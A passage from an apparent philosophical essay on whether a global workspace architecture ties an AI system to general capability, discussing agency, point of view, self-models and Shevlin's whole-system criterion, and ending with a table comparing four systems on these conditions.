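Whether requiring agency or thinking would tie a workspace to general capability depends on how demanding the definitions are. The charger robot is an agent if an agent is anything that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. It isn't one if an agent must form plans, revise them and pursue new goals, but that definition already includes much of what general capability means. Likewise, the toys think if thinking covers any use of stored information, but if it means reasoning well about unfamiliar subjects, the condition is no longer independent of general capability.

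Having a point of view is easier to define. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith emphasises the difference between changes that an animal causes and changes that come from outside. When a person turns their head, the image of the room moves across their eyes, but they don't think the room has moved. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that a language agent could make this distinction by keeping a list of the changes it has caused. The charger robot's builder could similarly program it to store the angle of each turn and subtract it from the apparent movement of the lamp. The robot could then detect whether someone had moved the lamp, but it would still drive to the window when the charger beeped.

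A richer self-model might contribute more. Juliani and colleagues expect a model of attention to help an agent adapt to new situations. Phua's agent was better at detecting errors and withstanding noise when it had a self-model, but the self-model's effect on entirely new tasks is unknown.

Other possible conditions concern hardware. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, argues that a computer could have the right organisation for consciousness but implement it in the wrong way. The implementation may matter for consciousness, but two machines that give the same outputs at the same speed are equally capable, so a purely physical condition of this kind can't tie a workspace to general capability.

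### Judging the whole system

In *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument*, Shevlin suggests avoiding trivial realisations by including general intelligence in the criteria for consciousness. A theory would then attribute consciousness based on what the whole system can do, rather than on whether it has one particular mechanism. A simple robot would not meet these criteria, even if it had a global workspace.

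Limiting the claim to generally intelligent systems can be informative when the claim is about consciousness, because general intelligence and consciousness are different properties. When the claim is about general capability, the same limit makes it true by definition. "A workspace is sufficient for general capability in any generally intelligent system" is true, but it would stay true if "a workspace" were replaced with anything else.

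The proposal is more useful for classifying systems before studying their structure. Researchers could measure a wide range of abilities first, then look for structures that the capable systems share and the others lack. They would still need to change those structures one at a time to find out which contribute to capability. Behaviour also can't show which part of a system is responsible for its capability. Shevlin acknowledges a similar gap for consciousness, since his proposal doesn't explain why some of a conscious being's states are conscious and others are not.

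### Comparing four systems

Several conditions might matter only in combination. He and Wu's model has a learned code, handles new combinations of facts and passes the recombination test, but it is still very narrow. Most of what it lacks is quantity: more modules with their own knowledge, messages about more subjects, and longer and more varied chains of steps. Any exact threshold for these quantities would be hard to justify, so it is more useful to ask how performance on new tasks changes as they increase.

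| Condition | Charger robot | CMattie | Shanahan's robot | He and Wu's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many able modules | No, four very simple ones | Partly in the design, but mostly stand-ins in the tests | No, a few trained look-up networks | No, only two hold records |
| Rich, combinable content | No, four fixed messages | Partly, details in fixed slots | No, images whose parts it can't recombine | Partly, new combinations within a small range |
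| Learned common code | No | No, programmers chose the labels | No, a script fixed it | Yes |
| Maintenance in the workspace | Holds one message until the next | Keeps recent broadcasts in a separate memory | Holds an image for several cycles | Only while producing one word |
| Processing in the workspace | No | Unknown | Very little, if any | Mixes messages by weight |
| Long, varied chains of queries | No, two steps | Unknown | No, two short rehearsals | No, four rounds per word |
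| Learns to use new modules | No | Unknown | No, needs a new training script | No, needs new training |
| Verified recombination | Yes, in a very simple case | Unknown | Unknown, as nobody has run a transplant test | Yes, in 97.2 per cent of cases |
| Thought or agency | Agency only on a weak definition | Agency only on a weak definition | Agency on a weak definition, since it compares two actions | No agency, and thought only on a weak definition |
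| Point of view | No, but easy to add in a simple form | Unknown | Partly, since it predicts the results of its own turns | No, since it doesn't act on its surroundings |
| General capability of the whole system | No | No | No | No |
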